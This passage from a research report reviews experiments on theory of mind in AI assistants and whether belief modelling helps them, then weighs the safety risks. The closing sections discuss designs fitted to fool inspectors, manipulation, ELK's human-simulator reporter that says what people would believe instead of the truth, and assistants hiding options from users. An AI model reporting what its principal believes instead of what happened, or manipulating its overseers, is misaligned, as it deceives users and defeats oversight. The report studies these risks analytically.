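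ToMnet could see everything, but some of the agents it watched could see only part of their surroundings, so it had to predict the behaviour of agents that had less information than it did. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that ToMnet passed the swapped-object version of the Sally-Anne test described earlier, and that it had implicitly learned that agents can hold false beliefs. In another experiment, they trained it to predict the agents' beliefs explicitly.

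The implicit result is more relevant here because it suggests that a network can become sensitive to false beliefs just by learning to predict behaviour, without any labels for those beliefs. As with children, however, a correct prediction doesn't show that the network represents a belief. Furthermore, ToMnet was trained only to predict other agents. It had no principal and no goal of its own to pursue, so the experiment doesn't show that an assistant would become sensitive to false beliefs by being rewarded for sending the right file.

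ToMnet's predictions also depended on which agents it was trained on. A simpler experiment used several kinds of agent that moved at random, some much more predictable than others. A ToMnet trained on one kind learned to make predictions suited to that kind, while one trained on a mixture learned to infer which kind it was observing.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, found that a model's predictions can be less accurate when it is trained on one type of actor at a time than on a mixture. They compared ToMnet with their own version, Trait-ToM, in which an actor's past behaviour sets the weights of the network that predicts its next move. The actors had to collect a key and then go to the door of the same colour. The models had to predict whether an actor was trying to find something, go to it or pick it up at each moment. For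 actors that searched by testing guesses about where things were, Trait-ToM was right 82% of the time after training on a mixture of actors, but only about 55% of the time after training on one type at a time. ToMnet's accuracy fell from 76% to 53% or 47%, depending on the order of the types.

Trait-ToM also learned to distinguish actors by how far they could see, without any labels for this. When the researchers plotted the weights it generated for each actor, actors that could see similar distances clustered together. An observer needs this information to work out who has noticed a change. Trait-ToM uses these weights to make its predictions, so they affect its output by design. However, the clusters represent how far an actor can see in general, not where it thinks a particular door is.

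### An assistant for an actor who is wrong

Nguyen and colleagues then gave the predictions to an assistant. As soon as an actor had collected its key, the researchers swapped its door with another, so an actor that did not see the swap went to the wrong place. The assistant could see the whole grid and tell the actor what to do, and the actor always obeyed. Each piece of help carried a penalty, so the assistant had to learn when to stay silent.

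One version of the assistant followed a fixed procedure. It used the theory-of-mind module to predict the actor's goal and next action, and offered help if that action was not the best one. Another version learned when to help by reinforcement learning, with the module's predictions as part of its input. Actors with either version succeeded more often than actors working alone, and the learned version did better than the fixed one. Learned assistants that used Trait-ToM had higher success rates than those that used ToMnet, and gave less help.

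This resembles the folder case, since someone moves an object and the assistant has to help a person who doesn't know. But it doesn't show that the assistant needed a theory-of-mind module. The comparisons were between assistants with different modules and between assisted and unaided actors, and none included an assistant with no module. Such an assistant might have done well, because the key's colour reveals which door the actor wants. If it noticed the key, it could direct the actor to the matching door without representing where the actor thought that door was. The module probably helped most with judging when an actor would manage alone.

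The experiment also doesn't show that learning to assist produces a belief model. The researchers trained the module separately, using actors that reported their own intentions, and training the assistant didn't change the module. The module predicted goals, intentions and actions, not beliefs. The assistant that followed the procedure used these predictions only because its designers had instructed it to.

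### Goals inside agents trained to cooperate

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, tested whether agents learn to represent each other's intentions without being designed to. They trained three agents with a shared reward to move around a plane and cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. The agents received no information about where the others were heading. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict from one agent's internal activity which landmark each of the others would end up on.

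In the first of the network's two hidden layers, the probe was right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess. It did less well on the agent's raw observations. Since the layer is computed from those observations, it can't contain more information than they do, so the network must have made the information easier to read. The agent's chosen movements revealed nothing about the others' destinations.

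These results came from a modified training method, because the standard one produced misleading probe scores. Under standard training, each agent developed a favourite landmark. In one run, agent 3 went to landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the agents covered all three landmarks. A probe could therefore predict agent 3's destination almost perfectly by always giving the same answer, regardless of the other agents' internal states. Matiisen and colleagues reduced the bias by randomly changing the order of the agents in each episode. A similar bias could affect a study of Ana's beliefs if she were nearly always wrong about the same folder.

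The preferences also made coordination with new partners worse. The researchers paired each trained agent with two simple agents that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. In the same run, agent 3 and its partners covered all the landmarks in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was free, but in only 2% when landmark 2 was free. Agents trained in random order did about as well with the simple partners as with each other.

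Part of the probe's success may come from detecting an agent's own plan instead of a representation of its partner's goal. If the three agents always spread out perfectly, an agent that knew only its own destination could rule out that landmark for the others, and a guess between the remaining two would be right half the time. This alone can't account for scores near 70%. The researchers also did not test whether the agent used the information the probe detected.

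The probe tested for goals rather than beliefs. Every agent could see where everything was, so none could be wrong about a landmark's location, and the training gave them no incentive to represent anyone's beliefs.

### Story characters and users in language models

Language models are more likely to have had training that could produce belief models, at least for characters in stories. Novels and news reports often describe people who act on false beliefs, and predicting the next word often requires distinguishing what a character thinks from what the narrator has revealed. Ordinary text probably teaches a model less about its user's beliefs, because transcripts of conversations with assistants rarely record what the user has seen.

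Training a network to predict sequences can produce an internal model that affects what the network does. Richens and Everitt describe a language model that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its internal activity contained a readable representation of the board. When the researchers changed that representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training.

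Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used similar methods to study beliefs. They gave open language models short stories in which a character either noticed or missed a change. Linear probes could detect from the models' internal activity whether a belief was true from the character's point of view and from that of an observer who knew everything. Shifting the activity in the directions the probes had found substantially changed the models' performance on questions about beliefs.

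The states were therefore causal as well as decodable. But in stories like these, a character is mistaken because she missed the change, so the states might represent what she saw rather than what she believed.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of how a model answers questions about belief. In its test stories, two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. The model links each character to an object and its state. When asked what a character believes, it looks back to find the matching state. If the story specifies that one character can see the other, the model uses this to retrieve what the observer would have learned. The researchers tested each stage by replacing parts of the model's internal activity and checking whether its answer changed as predicted.

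This is strong evidence of a causal mechanism for tracking the beliefs of story characters. The links between character, object and state resemble registrations, and the mechanism works for at least one way a character can learn about a change. But the model retrieves a character's belief when it is asked about that belief. Ana only asks her agent to send a file, so the agent would have to retrieve her belief unprompted and use it to choose what to send.

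These experiments used models that are now well behind the best, and newer models may track beliefs differently.

There is also evidence that language models represent the people they are talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a chat model's internal estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Here too, changing the estimates changed the model's replies. The estimates concerned the model's actual user, but they covered the user's traits rather than the user's beliefs. An assistant might use an estimate of Ana's education to decide how to explain a contract, but could not use it to work out which folder she thinks the contract is in.

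## Whether inferring mental states improves language-model assistants

A language model may be able to infer what a user believes but not do so when the user asks it to send a file. Developers can try to change this by telling the model to infer the user's beliefs before it answers, by training it on questions about other minds, or by pairing it with a second model that keeps notes on the user. Researchers have tested all three approaches, and some found large improvements while others found none, but they used different tasks and often meant different things by "mental state".

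### Requests that rest on a false belief

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, a benchmark of 390 cases in which a user's request rests on a false belief. In its main example, a user runs a Python program and gets an error about a missing module. He assumes the package is missing and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. If the agent reinstalls the package, it will have done what he asked, but he will get the same error again.

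The cases cover personal preferences, software, education and culture. Each specifies the true situation, what the user has seen, what the user believes, and a profile of the user's background and habits. The model under test gets only the request and what the user has seen, sometimes with five or ten turns of the user's earlier attempts to solve the problem.

Ruan and colleagues compared two ways of asking for help. In the separate condition, the model answered three unconnected questions: what the user believes, what kind of person the user is, and how to help. The question about how to help did not mention mental states, and the model couldn't see its other answers. In the guided condition, the model inferred the belief and the profile and used them to write a solution, all in one answer. A language model acting as judge then marked each solution against a checklist. These are the average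 percentages across the four subjects:

| Model | Separate | Guided | Gain | Guided, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.41 | 37.45 | 13.04 | 68.44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.60 | 31.21 | 11.61 | 62.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 5.47 | 11.20 | 5.73 | 28.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.55 | 37.94 | 5.39 | 69.39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.32 | 47.55 | 5.23 | 61.52 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.81 | 15.72 | 1.91 | 42.33 |

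Every model improved on average, but some did worse in particular subjects. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 31.87 to 27.49 on personal preferences, and Qwen3.5-9B was slightly worse on software.

The separate condition also suggests that models often fail to use what they can infer. On software problems, GPT-5.6 Sol met 57% of the checklist for the user's belief but only 24% of the one for the solution. This gap resembles the earlier distinction between literal and functional theory of mind, though its size means little because the two checklists may not be equally hard. *SimpleToM*, a benchmark that Ruan and colleagues cite, examines a similar gap between inferring a mental state and using it to predict or judge behaviour.

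A model that describes the user's beliefs also writes more before it reaches a solution, and the extra reasoning might explain the improvement. Ruan and colleagues tested this with an ordinary instruction to reason step by step. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 26.0 with that instruction, hardly more than in the separate condition, and 37.5 when it inferred the user's mental state. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 20.7 with step-by-step reasoning and 31.2 with mental-state inference. Both models did better with mental-state inference in all four subjects, so longer reasoning does not explain their gains.

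The researchers then supplied the mental states directly, giving models the user's correct belief and profile, the belief alone, the profile alone, or a belief and profile from a different case. Correct information generally improved the solutions, even when partial. Information from a different case lowered the average score of every model tested. This suggests that the improvement depended on the information being correct, since the mismatched descriptions should also have helped if any description of a user's mind were enough to make a model more careful.

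Ruan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards for inferring the belief, inferring the profile and solving the problem. With ten turns of history, its solution scores rose by 8 to 11 points in each subject, including 9 points in culture, which the training data did not cover. In one software case, a developer's database tool failed with a certificate error, and he asked for a fix to the way it read file paths. The untrained model accepted his diagnosis and corrected the paths, but the trained model found that the tool never received the certificate settings. However, the training rewarded beliefs and solutions together, so rewarding solutions alone might have produced the same gains.

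### What the gain may consist of

Every user in BASIS is mistaken, so the benchmark cannot test how models handle accurate requests. A prompt that made models suspicious of every request could raise their scores on BASIS while making them worse for users who are right.

A model may also score better because it knows more about the world, rather than about the user. In one of the culture cases, a home cook wants to make the broth for a Chinese hot pot and asks how to dissolve sesame paste in a large pot of boiling water. InternLM, a weaker model, suggested binding the mixture with egg yolk or cornstarch. GPT-5 explained that the paste is a dipping sauce and suggested a different way to make the broth. It also explained the cook's confusion well, by comparison with miso and stock cubes. But a helper who knew only that the cook wanted broth and that sesame paste is a sauce could have given the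 same advice.

Ana's case is harder because her false belief hides her goal. The cook and the user with the Python error have plain goals, but their false beliefs led them to choose the wrong means. A helper can discover that by checking whether the request would achieve its purpose. Ruan and colleagues compared mental-state inference with step-by-step reasoning, but not with a simple instruction to check that the request would work. For users like the cook, that instruction might be as effective as mental-state inference.

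The experiment with shuffled information only partly answers this objection. It shows that the content of the description matters, but a description of someone else's misunderstanding could impair the performance of a model that would have performed well without one.

Longer histories raised scores far more than the guided prompt did, but they also contain information about the world. In each history, the user acts on the false belief and sees the result, so the model learns about both the user's belief and the real situation. In the culture cases, ten turns of history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's solution score from 41 to 66 but its belief score only from 68 to 70. Most of the gain in solution score probably came from a better understanding of the problem. The researchers ran the separate condition only without histories, so they didn't test whether asking about beliefs still helps a model that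 has seen the user's attempts fail.

The marking has weaknesses as well. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the models tested and had the second-largest gain. In a sample of 300 answers, its marks for solutions matched people's 83% of the time, which is good but leaves room for bias. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the checklists, and its instructions required answers to refute the user's misconception explicitly. A model that has just described what the user believes is more likely to say that the belief is wrong, and could gain marks for this even if it recommended the same action as before.

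Language models also wrote the cases, under instructions to make each user firmly believe a wrong theory and be slow to give it up. Human raters found the cases believable, with average ratings of about 4.3 out of 5. Real users often mention their doubts, or change their minds when a fix fails, which would make their mistakes easier to handle.

### Enhancements that did not help with practical tasks

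Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, reached a much less favourable result. They tested whether the gains from four published methods for improving theory of mind carried over to conversations with users. One method prompts the model to predict how a situation will develop and reflect on it, and another prompts it to take a person's perspective. The other two train the model on theory-of-mind questions, either by imitating correct answers or by reinforcement learning. Most such questions are about characters in stories, so the researchers rewrote the prompts for conversation and replaced the main character's name in the training data with "I".

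All four methods had raised scores on existing theory-of-mind tests, but none produced a statistically significant improvement on practical tasks, which included answering exam questions with a simulated user, writing code and editing documents. On the exam questions, GPT-4o averaged 83.18% without any of the methods, and the three applicable to it changed this by between −0.55 and +0.25 points. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 71.38%, and all four methods lowered its score, by 0.40 to 1.76 points. The only statistically significant change on these questions was a 6.55-point fall in physics for the Llama model trained by imitation.

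The results were better for counselling and emotional support. Both prompting methods significantly raised GPT-4o's average rating on a set of mental-health conversations, from 7.37 to 7.58 (a statistically significant increase). Training Llama was riskier, as reinforcement learning lowered its rating for ethical conduct by 0.35 on one set of conversations and 0.40 on another. In one study, 100 people chatted about problems such as academic pressure and ranked anonymous replies. They showed no consistent preference for any version (p = 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama). They did not try the practical tasks.

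GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B both date from 2024, and current models are far better, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a 2026 assistant would gain. It is stronger evidence that a higher score on story questions does not by itself make an assistant more useful.

Whether inferring mental states helps may depend as much on the task as on the language model. The right answer to a physics question is the same whatever the user believes, although her beliefs might affect how best to explain it. In one conversation that Gong and colleagues describe, the user mentioned having taken photos at an art gallery. Without an enhancement, GPT-4o or Llama gave a bland reply and invited questions, while the enhanced versions speculated about what the user might want to know. The user had made no mistake for the models to find and had given them little other evidence to infer from.

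### Remembering what a user prefers

The largest gain comes from an assistant that models preferences. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired a coding agent with a second model, which they call a theory-of-mind agent. The second model keeps transcripts of past sessions, an analysis of each, and an overall profile of the user. It updates these records when a session ends, and the coding agent can consult it during a task.

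The researchers tested the pair on 500 software problems, replacing the full descriptions with vague instructions. GPT-5 played the user, following one of 15 profiles derived from real developers' sessions. The agent could ask the simulated user questions and had access to 20 past sessions with the same user. A problem counted as solved if the agent's code passed the problem's tests.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent, the pair solved 59.7% of the problems and the coding agent alone solved 18.1%. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%.) For every model, letting the coding agent search the old sessions itself worked less well than the pairing. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching reduced the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raw records are not much use until an agent turns them into definite constraints, such as which tools the user likes.

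Some of the gain may come from adding a second model rather than from modelling the user. The second model was Claude Sonnet 4 in all the main comparisons, so the weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also paired with a stronger model. In a trial on 100 problems, a single agent that did both the coding and the user modelling solved only 27%, which suggests that dividing the work helped. The second model did not have to be strong, however. With the much cheaper GPT-5 nano in that role, the pair still solved 38% of a sample of 100 problems, for an extra 2 cents per session.

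The profiles in ToM-SWE contain very little about beliefs. Typical entries record that a developer prefers TypeScript, wants tests before code, likes short answers or expects all questions at the start. None of the examples records what the developer believes about a file's contents or the cause of a program's failure. In this report's terms, the second model has a goal model and notes on how to talk to the user.

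Such notes probably help code pass its tests because the simulated users know the full problem but are particular about how they share it. Some answer only the first of several questions, and some refuse to answer once work has begun. An agent that knows this can ask the most important question early, before any others. The missing information is about the software problem, and the user is right about it. On Ambig-SWE, the benchmark of incomplete problem descriptions discussed earlier, agents had no past sessions to draw on, and the gain was smaller, from 51.9% to 63.4%.

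Zhou and colleagues also gave the system to 17 professional developers, who used it for three weeks on their own work. It made 174 suggestions over 209 sessions. The developers accepted 74% unchanged and another 12% after editing them. Some suggestions were specific to the developer, but others, such as adding tests for a new function, would suit almost any developer. The study had no control group, so it cannot show that the system made the developers work faster or better, and the researchers do not claim it does.

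### Filling in what an instruction leaves out

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, tested language models in the maze of doors, keys and gems that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for CLIPS. A simulated principal walks towards a gem and asks for help, and the agent, Tomcat, must work out which gem the principal wants and plan how to fetch the keys. Of the 20 scenarios, 8 have clear instructions, 6 have incomplete instructions and 6 have ambiguous instructions. In one scenario, the principal asks for "a red key for this door", but two red doors block the way to the gem, so a helpful agent brings two red keys.

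The researchers compared two prompts. The shorter one gave the model the rules and two worked problems. The longer one gave it seven examples with step-by-step reasoning, and extra rules that included an instruction to apply theory of mind. They also tested 52 people, who received nearly the same information as the shorter prompt contained. These figures show how often each identified the principal's goal, and how often they produced a fully correct plan:

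| Agent | Goal, shorter prompt | Goal, longer prompt | Plan, shorter prompt | Plan, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| People | 80% | not applicable | 71% | not applicable |

All three models did much better with the longer prompt, and two of them then did about as well as people. But the prompt made several changes at once, including adding a rule to check each answer against the map, so the instruction about theory of mind may have contributed little. There were only 20 scenarios, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 differed on goals by just one.

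As in CLIPS, the agent has to infer a goal, which it can do from the map, the principal's movements and the request. Even the principal who asks for one red key may not be mistaken about anything. If the principal has overlooked the second door, an agent that knows which gem the principal wants can count the doors itself.

Saad and colleagues excluded instructions that contain false information. They consider such instructions less typical of cooperation, and say that including them would shift the task towards problems such as detecting deception. But Ana's instruction rests on a false belief even though she is cooperating fully.

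The same paper also cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people and an agent worked together in real time in a shared workspace. The agent's theory of mind improved understanding but not the team's overall performance, which can happen when understanding a teammate better doesn't lead a partner to a better action.

### Tracking beliefs when the question is about beliefs

Explicit belief tracking helps models a great deal with direct questions about what somebody believes. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) describes a procedure in which a model goes through a story and records, at each step, the true situation, what each character could observe, what each therefore believes, and what each will do. A belief changes only when the character sees an event or receives a message about it.

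A version of Claude Opus scored highest with this procedure, averaging 95.94% across five theory-of-mind benchmarks. GPT-5.4 improved from 72.61% when answering directly to 95.64% with the procedure, and the much smaller Qwen3-14B improved from 45.86% to 95.00%. Telling models to organise their own reasoning under similar headings was far less reliable. The procedure also worked less well when models could freely override its conclusions, because they often rejected correct ones.

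A version with no language model scored 100% on one benchmark, a set of stories modelled on the Sally-Anne test. It averaged 75.63% across all five benchmarks, despite scoring only 6.75% on one of them. The researchers had adjusted its rules after seeing the test questions, but not the answers. Qian and colleagues take this as a warning that some of these benchmarks may overstate models' theory of mind.

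The procedure could answer correctly in both versions of the folder case if asked where Ana thinks the contract is. Its rules would leave her belief unchanged while she was away and update it when her colleague's text arrived. But Qian and colleagues tested it only on questions about stories, not on tasks where it had to help someone.

### When inference pays

These results make more sense if belief inference is useful only when the user has a false belief, the error affects what the agent should do, and the task provides evidence of the error. It should add little when the request is accurate, as in the earlier calculations for the folder case.

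BASIS and the experiments by Gong and colleagues fit this explanation. Models gained from inferring mental states when every user was mistaken, and gained nothing significant on practical tasks where the user's beliefs rarely affected the right answer. But almost everything else differed too, which weakens the comparison. Ruan and colleagues asked newer models about the user they were talking to, whereas the methods in the other experiments came largely from work on stories.

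The age and size of the models could explain part of the difference. In BASIS, Qwen3.5-9B gained less than 2 points even though every request rested on a false belief. Llama 3.1 8B is about the same size and older, so it might have gained little on those cases too. Its failure to improve on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that the accuracy of the request matters. But ability cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best scores in both conditions and gained less than half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

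Claude Sonnet 5's loss on personal preferences may be due to a lack of evidence about the user. Without a history, the model had to guess what the user was like from a sentence or two, and a wrong guess could make its advice worse. With five turns of history, its guided score in this subject rose from 27 to 72. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the histories also contained more information about the problem.

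The explanation must be broader to cover the coding and maze experiments. Their users were not mistaken about the facts, yet agents that inferred something about them did much better. The agents were missing the developer's habits in the coding experiment and the gem the principal wanted in the maze experiment. Inference about a person seems to help whenever the right action depends on something hidden about that person that the agent can find out. False beliefs are one case of this. A large gain in ToM-SWE is therefore not evidence that an assistant needs a belief model.

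Another test, by Ruan and colleagues, used a benchmark in which three or four agents each hold some facts that the others lack, discuss a problem for eight rounds and then choose an answer. Telling the agents to consider what the others might know or believe raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 67.4 to 75.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 71.5 to 79.2. On a second benchmark, where one agent questions others that can each search a single website, the same approach added 4 to 5 points. The prompts also contained practical advice, such as to share evidence that others may lack and to ask targeted questions, which could have helped without any inference about mental states. Still, the gains appeared where agents had unequal information, as the explanation predicts.

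A proper test would use the same requests with users who are right and users who are wrong. In half the cases, the agent's records would show that the user had learned about the change, as when the colleague texts Ana. Each model would answer with no special prompt, with an instruction to check the facts, and with an instruction to infer what the user believes. If inferring beliefs helps as its supporters hope, it should beat fact-checking on requests like Ana's, where the facts alone don't determine the user's goal. It also shouldn't lead the agent to override users who know what they are asking for.

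### How often requests rest on mistakes

How useful belief inference is in practice also depends on how many users are mistaken. Ruan and colleagues had software experts examine 100 real sessions between developers and coding agents. The developer's instruction was complete and correct in 53 sessions, incomplete in 24, incorrect in 14, and both incomplete and incorrect in 9. The often-quoted total of 47 flawed instructions includes the 24 that were only incomplete, which an agent might fill in by inferring the developer's goal or asking. The experts traced 25 of the 47 flaws to the developer's limited view of the project and 17 to the developer's preferences, experience or expertise.

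Following the instruction literally would not have been enough in any of these 47 sessions, but the agents did so in 22. In another 16, they asked a question that left the developer's misunderstanding in place, like asking Ana to confirm that she wants the file in folder A. They noticed the problem and acted on it in only 9 (19.1%).

The sample included only sessions longer than eight turns. Tasks that go smoothly often end sooner, so flawed instructions are probably less common across all coding sessions.

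A rough calculation shows why accurate requests matter so much. Suppose that 23% of instructions contain an error, as in this sample, and that inferring beliefs improves the answers to those by 13 points, GPT-5.6 Sol's average gain in BASIS. Over all instructions, the gain is

$$0.23 \times 13 \approx 3.0 \text{ points}$$

If the same prompt makes answers to the other 77% worse by more than 3.9 points, it does more harm than good. Gong and colleagues came closest to measuring that loss. Their enhancements changed overall scores on exam questions by between −1.76 and +0.25 points. A loss of 1.76 points would leave a small net gain, but exam questions give an assistant little opportunity to override a user who is right.

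## Whether a belief model makes an agent safer to delegate to

An agent that knows what Ana has seen can tell which of her mistakes need correcting and which of its own she would miss. If the second ability does more harm than the first does good, developers should prefer agents that know less about people.

### The case for systems that do not model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urge researchers to put more effort into powerful AI systems that work without human models. They use the term for any model that a system learns from people's statements, choices or approval, or that imitates human thinking. A belief model is one kind of human model. Kumar and Garrabrant offer several arguments, which they do not regard as decisive.

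Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about checking a system's work. Suppose engineers ask a very capable system to design a city's transit network, and the design looks good. If the system knows about transport but not about people, it could not have aimed for a design that merely looks good, so the engineers' approval is strong evidence of quality. A system that has learned what people approve of may have fitted its design to the same judgement the engineers use to check it. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

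Suppose, as an illustration, that one design in ten is bad and that inspectors pass every good one. They catch 80% of the bad designs from a system that does not model humans, but only 20% of those from a system that models the inspectors' judgement. A design that passes then has about a 2% chance of being bad if it came from the first system and about an 8% chance if it came from the second.

Avoiding human models doesn't make the check fully independent. If engineers keep rejecting flawed designs and adjusting the system until a design passes, they also select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts less often than the optimisation inside the system.

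*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is an edited transcript of a discussion of these ideas between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher. Shah mainly objects that a system without human models can't have human oversight of its reasoning. If people reward some ways of reasoning and penalise others, the system will probably learn about people in order to satisfy them. Engineers who want to avoid this can check only the finished design.

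Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that modelling people is close to manipulating them. A system that can predict which loopholes people will overlook needs only a small change, perhaps a programming error, to start exploiting those loopholes. In the discussion, Garrabrant said he meant close from an overseer's point of view. He thought people might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing legitimate assistance from manipulation. Shah agreed that oversight is harder here, but was much more optimistic that it could be done.

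Shah also thought that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task, and less on where its feedback comes from. A system that does physics needs to know little about people, even if people train it, whereas one that sells things needs to know a lot. Garrabrant replied that feedback on reasoning carries extra information about the people who give it. Shah accepted this for physics, but thought the extra information would make almost no difference in sales. Delegation is more like sales, because working out which file Ana means is a task about a person.

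Their other arguments concern what happens if something goes wrong:

- Errors could be worse if a system's goal refers to human preferences. OpenAI met a small version of this problem when a bug reversed the reward while it was training GPT-2 on human preferences. The model learned to write fluent text of the kind that raters had been told to mark lowest.
- If a system cares about what people value, others can threaten those things in order to control it.
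- A detailed model of a person might itself have experiences that matter morally.
- Predicting people who pursue goals might produce parts of the system that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk is small.

The last two arguments are weak when applied to an agent that records which folders Ana has opened. The argument about manipulation is stronger, because even this record shows what she is unlikely to notice.

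### Assistants that already know about people

Kumar and Garrabrant accept that systems without human models are harder to use. Someone has to turn a vague human need into a precise task that makes no reference to people, which is difficult even for a transit network, since its passengers are human. Shah added that the safety benefit may not last, because a system far more intelligent than people could start to learn about them quickly if it needed resources from the outside world. Garrabrant wanted to rely on systems without human models only until they had helped solve some of the harder problems.

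They suggested training AI in virtual environments, because training on human text and video seemed much more likely to produce models of humans. Developers instead train the language models behind today's assistants on enormous amounts of human text. The experiments described earlier found states inside language models that track the beliefs of story characters and the traits of users.

An office assistant designed without belief tracking would therefore still know something about people. It would be less helpful to Ana, and an inspector's approval would still not be an independent check. The proposal remains an option for specialised scientific systems. Shah favoured directing AI towards tasks that need little knowledge of people, such as predicting the structures of proteins, which AlphaFold does.

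A reader of the transcript asked about a compromise in which a system has unlimited ability at physical tasks but only a narrow theory of mind. For Ana's agent, the narrow theory of mind could be a separate record of which files and messages she has opened. This record would be easy to inspect, but a language model that consulted it would still have everything else it had learned about people. Kumar and Garrabrant thought developers should decide early whether to model people very well or not at all.

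### Reporting what is true or what the principal would believe

Suppose Ana asks whether the client has received the contract. Her agent sent the file in folder A, which was not the contract, so the true answer is no. If the agent answers by predicting what Ana would conclude from what she can see, it will say yes, because she thinks folder A held the contract and her outbox shows that the file was sent.

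*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general version of this problem. A model learns to predict what cameras will show, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever really happened. The model may have information about the tampering that the footage doesn't show.

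An obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the first model's internal information. People can supply the training answers for situations simple enough to understand. But two kinds of reporter would get all these answers right: a direct translator, which reports what the model's information implies about the world, and a human simulator, which predicts and reports what a person would believe after seeing the same pictures.

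The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when the person would be wrong. If the people who supply the answers are right in every training case, both reporters score 100%. If people are mistaken in 2% of cases and mark answers by what they believe, the direct translator scores 98% and the human simulator still scores 100%, so training would favour the human simulator, which gives the answers people already believe.

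Even perfect marking may not ensure that training produces the direct translator. *ELK prize results*, a later document from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano worked, discusses cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. A training method that favours simple or fast solutions could then produce the simulator even if the two scored equally.

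A human simulator has a model of what people believe, but uses it for the wrong purpose. Ana's agent needs the same information to detect that she is mistaken about folder A. To be safe, it must also keep her view separate from its own, and report its own when she asks what happened.

Removing the belief model would not guarantee honest answers. An agent could mislead Ana without representing her beliefs, for example by learning to report "sent" whenever the outbox contains an attachment. Feedback from people who know what happened would help with or without a belief model, just as it helps correct the mistaken ratings discussed earlier.

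### Hiding information from someone whose goal the agent shares

Even an assistant that fully shares its principal's goal must sometimes interfere with what she observes, by choosing an action that gives her less information than an equivalent one would. Emmons and colleagues find three incentives for an assistant to do this, and each disappears under certain conditions.

The first is to pass on something only the assistant knows. In their example, a person asks for a list of versions of a software package. Some won't work with her other software, but only the assistant knows which ones. If it can't tell her and can only remove entries from the list, its best policy is to remove the versions that won't work. Suppose six versions are available and three are compatible. A person who picks at random succeeds half the time with the full list and every time with the shortened one.

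Someone who knows this policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because the shortened list shows her which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of strategies never interferes in this broader sense, when the assistant's whole policy is considered. They also prove that the assistant never needs to take an interfering action if it has no private information, or if it can send the human unlimited messages that take no time or effort to read. In practice, messages take time to read, and people sometimes misunderstand them.

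The second incentive is to learn what the human prefers. An assistant could misdescribe the options so that her choice reveals a preference it will need to know later. It has this incentive if she simply picks what she likes best and cannot tell it more. Letting the assistant send her messages does not remove the incentive, but letting both of them send messages freely does.

The third incentive comes from human error. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which a person chooses each option with a probability that rises with its value:

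$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta \cdot \text{value}(a)}$$

A higher *β* means fewer mistakes. In the paper's example, a person chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. If she reads a long manual, she learns which is better and by how much. If she reads a short summary, she learns only which is better, so she treats the better setting as worth 4, the average of 1 and 7.

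With *β* = 1, someone who reads the summary chooses correctly about 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. Someone who reads the manual almost never chooses wrongly when the difference is 7, but does so 27% of the time when it is 1. She earns 3.86 on average, so an assistant acting in her interest should give her the summary.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper choosing between five products. Each product had one quality that only the shopper could see and another that the assistant might see. Hiding products always lowered the average result when the assistant had no private information, but became more worthwhile as the assistant had more of it. If the shopper chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, effectively choosing for her.

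Ana's agent can tell her that folder A contains the draft, so it has little reason to hide anything. But if she found that it had removed a file from her list, she could not tell from that alone whether it had done so for her benefit. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could say what they leave out and let users override them. An agent without a belief model could do this too, since "hide incompatible versions" is a rule about software.

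### Language models that produce beliefs by acting

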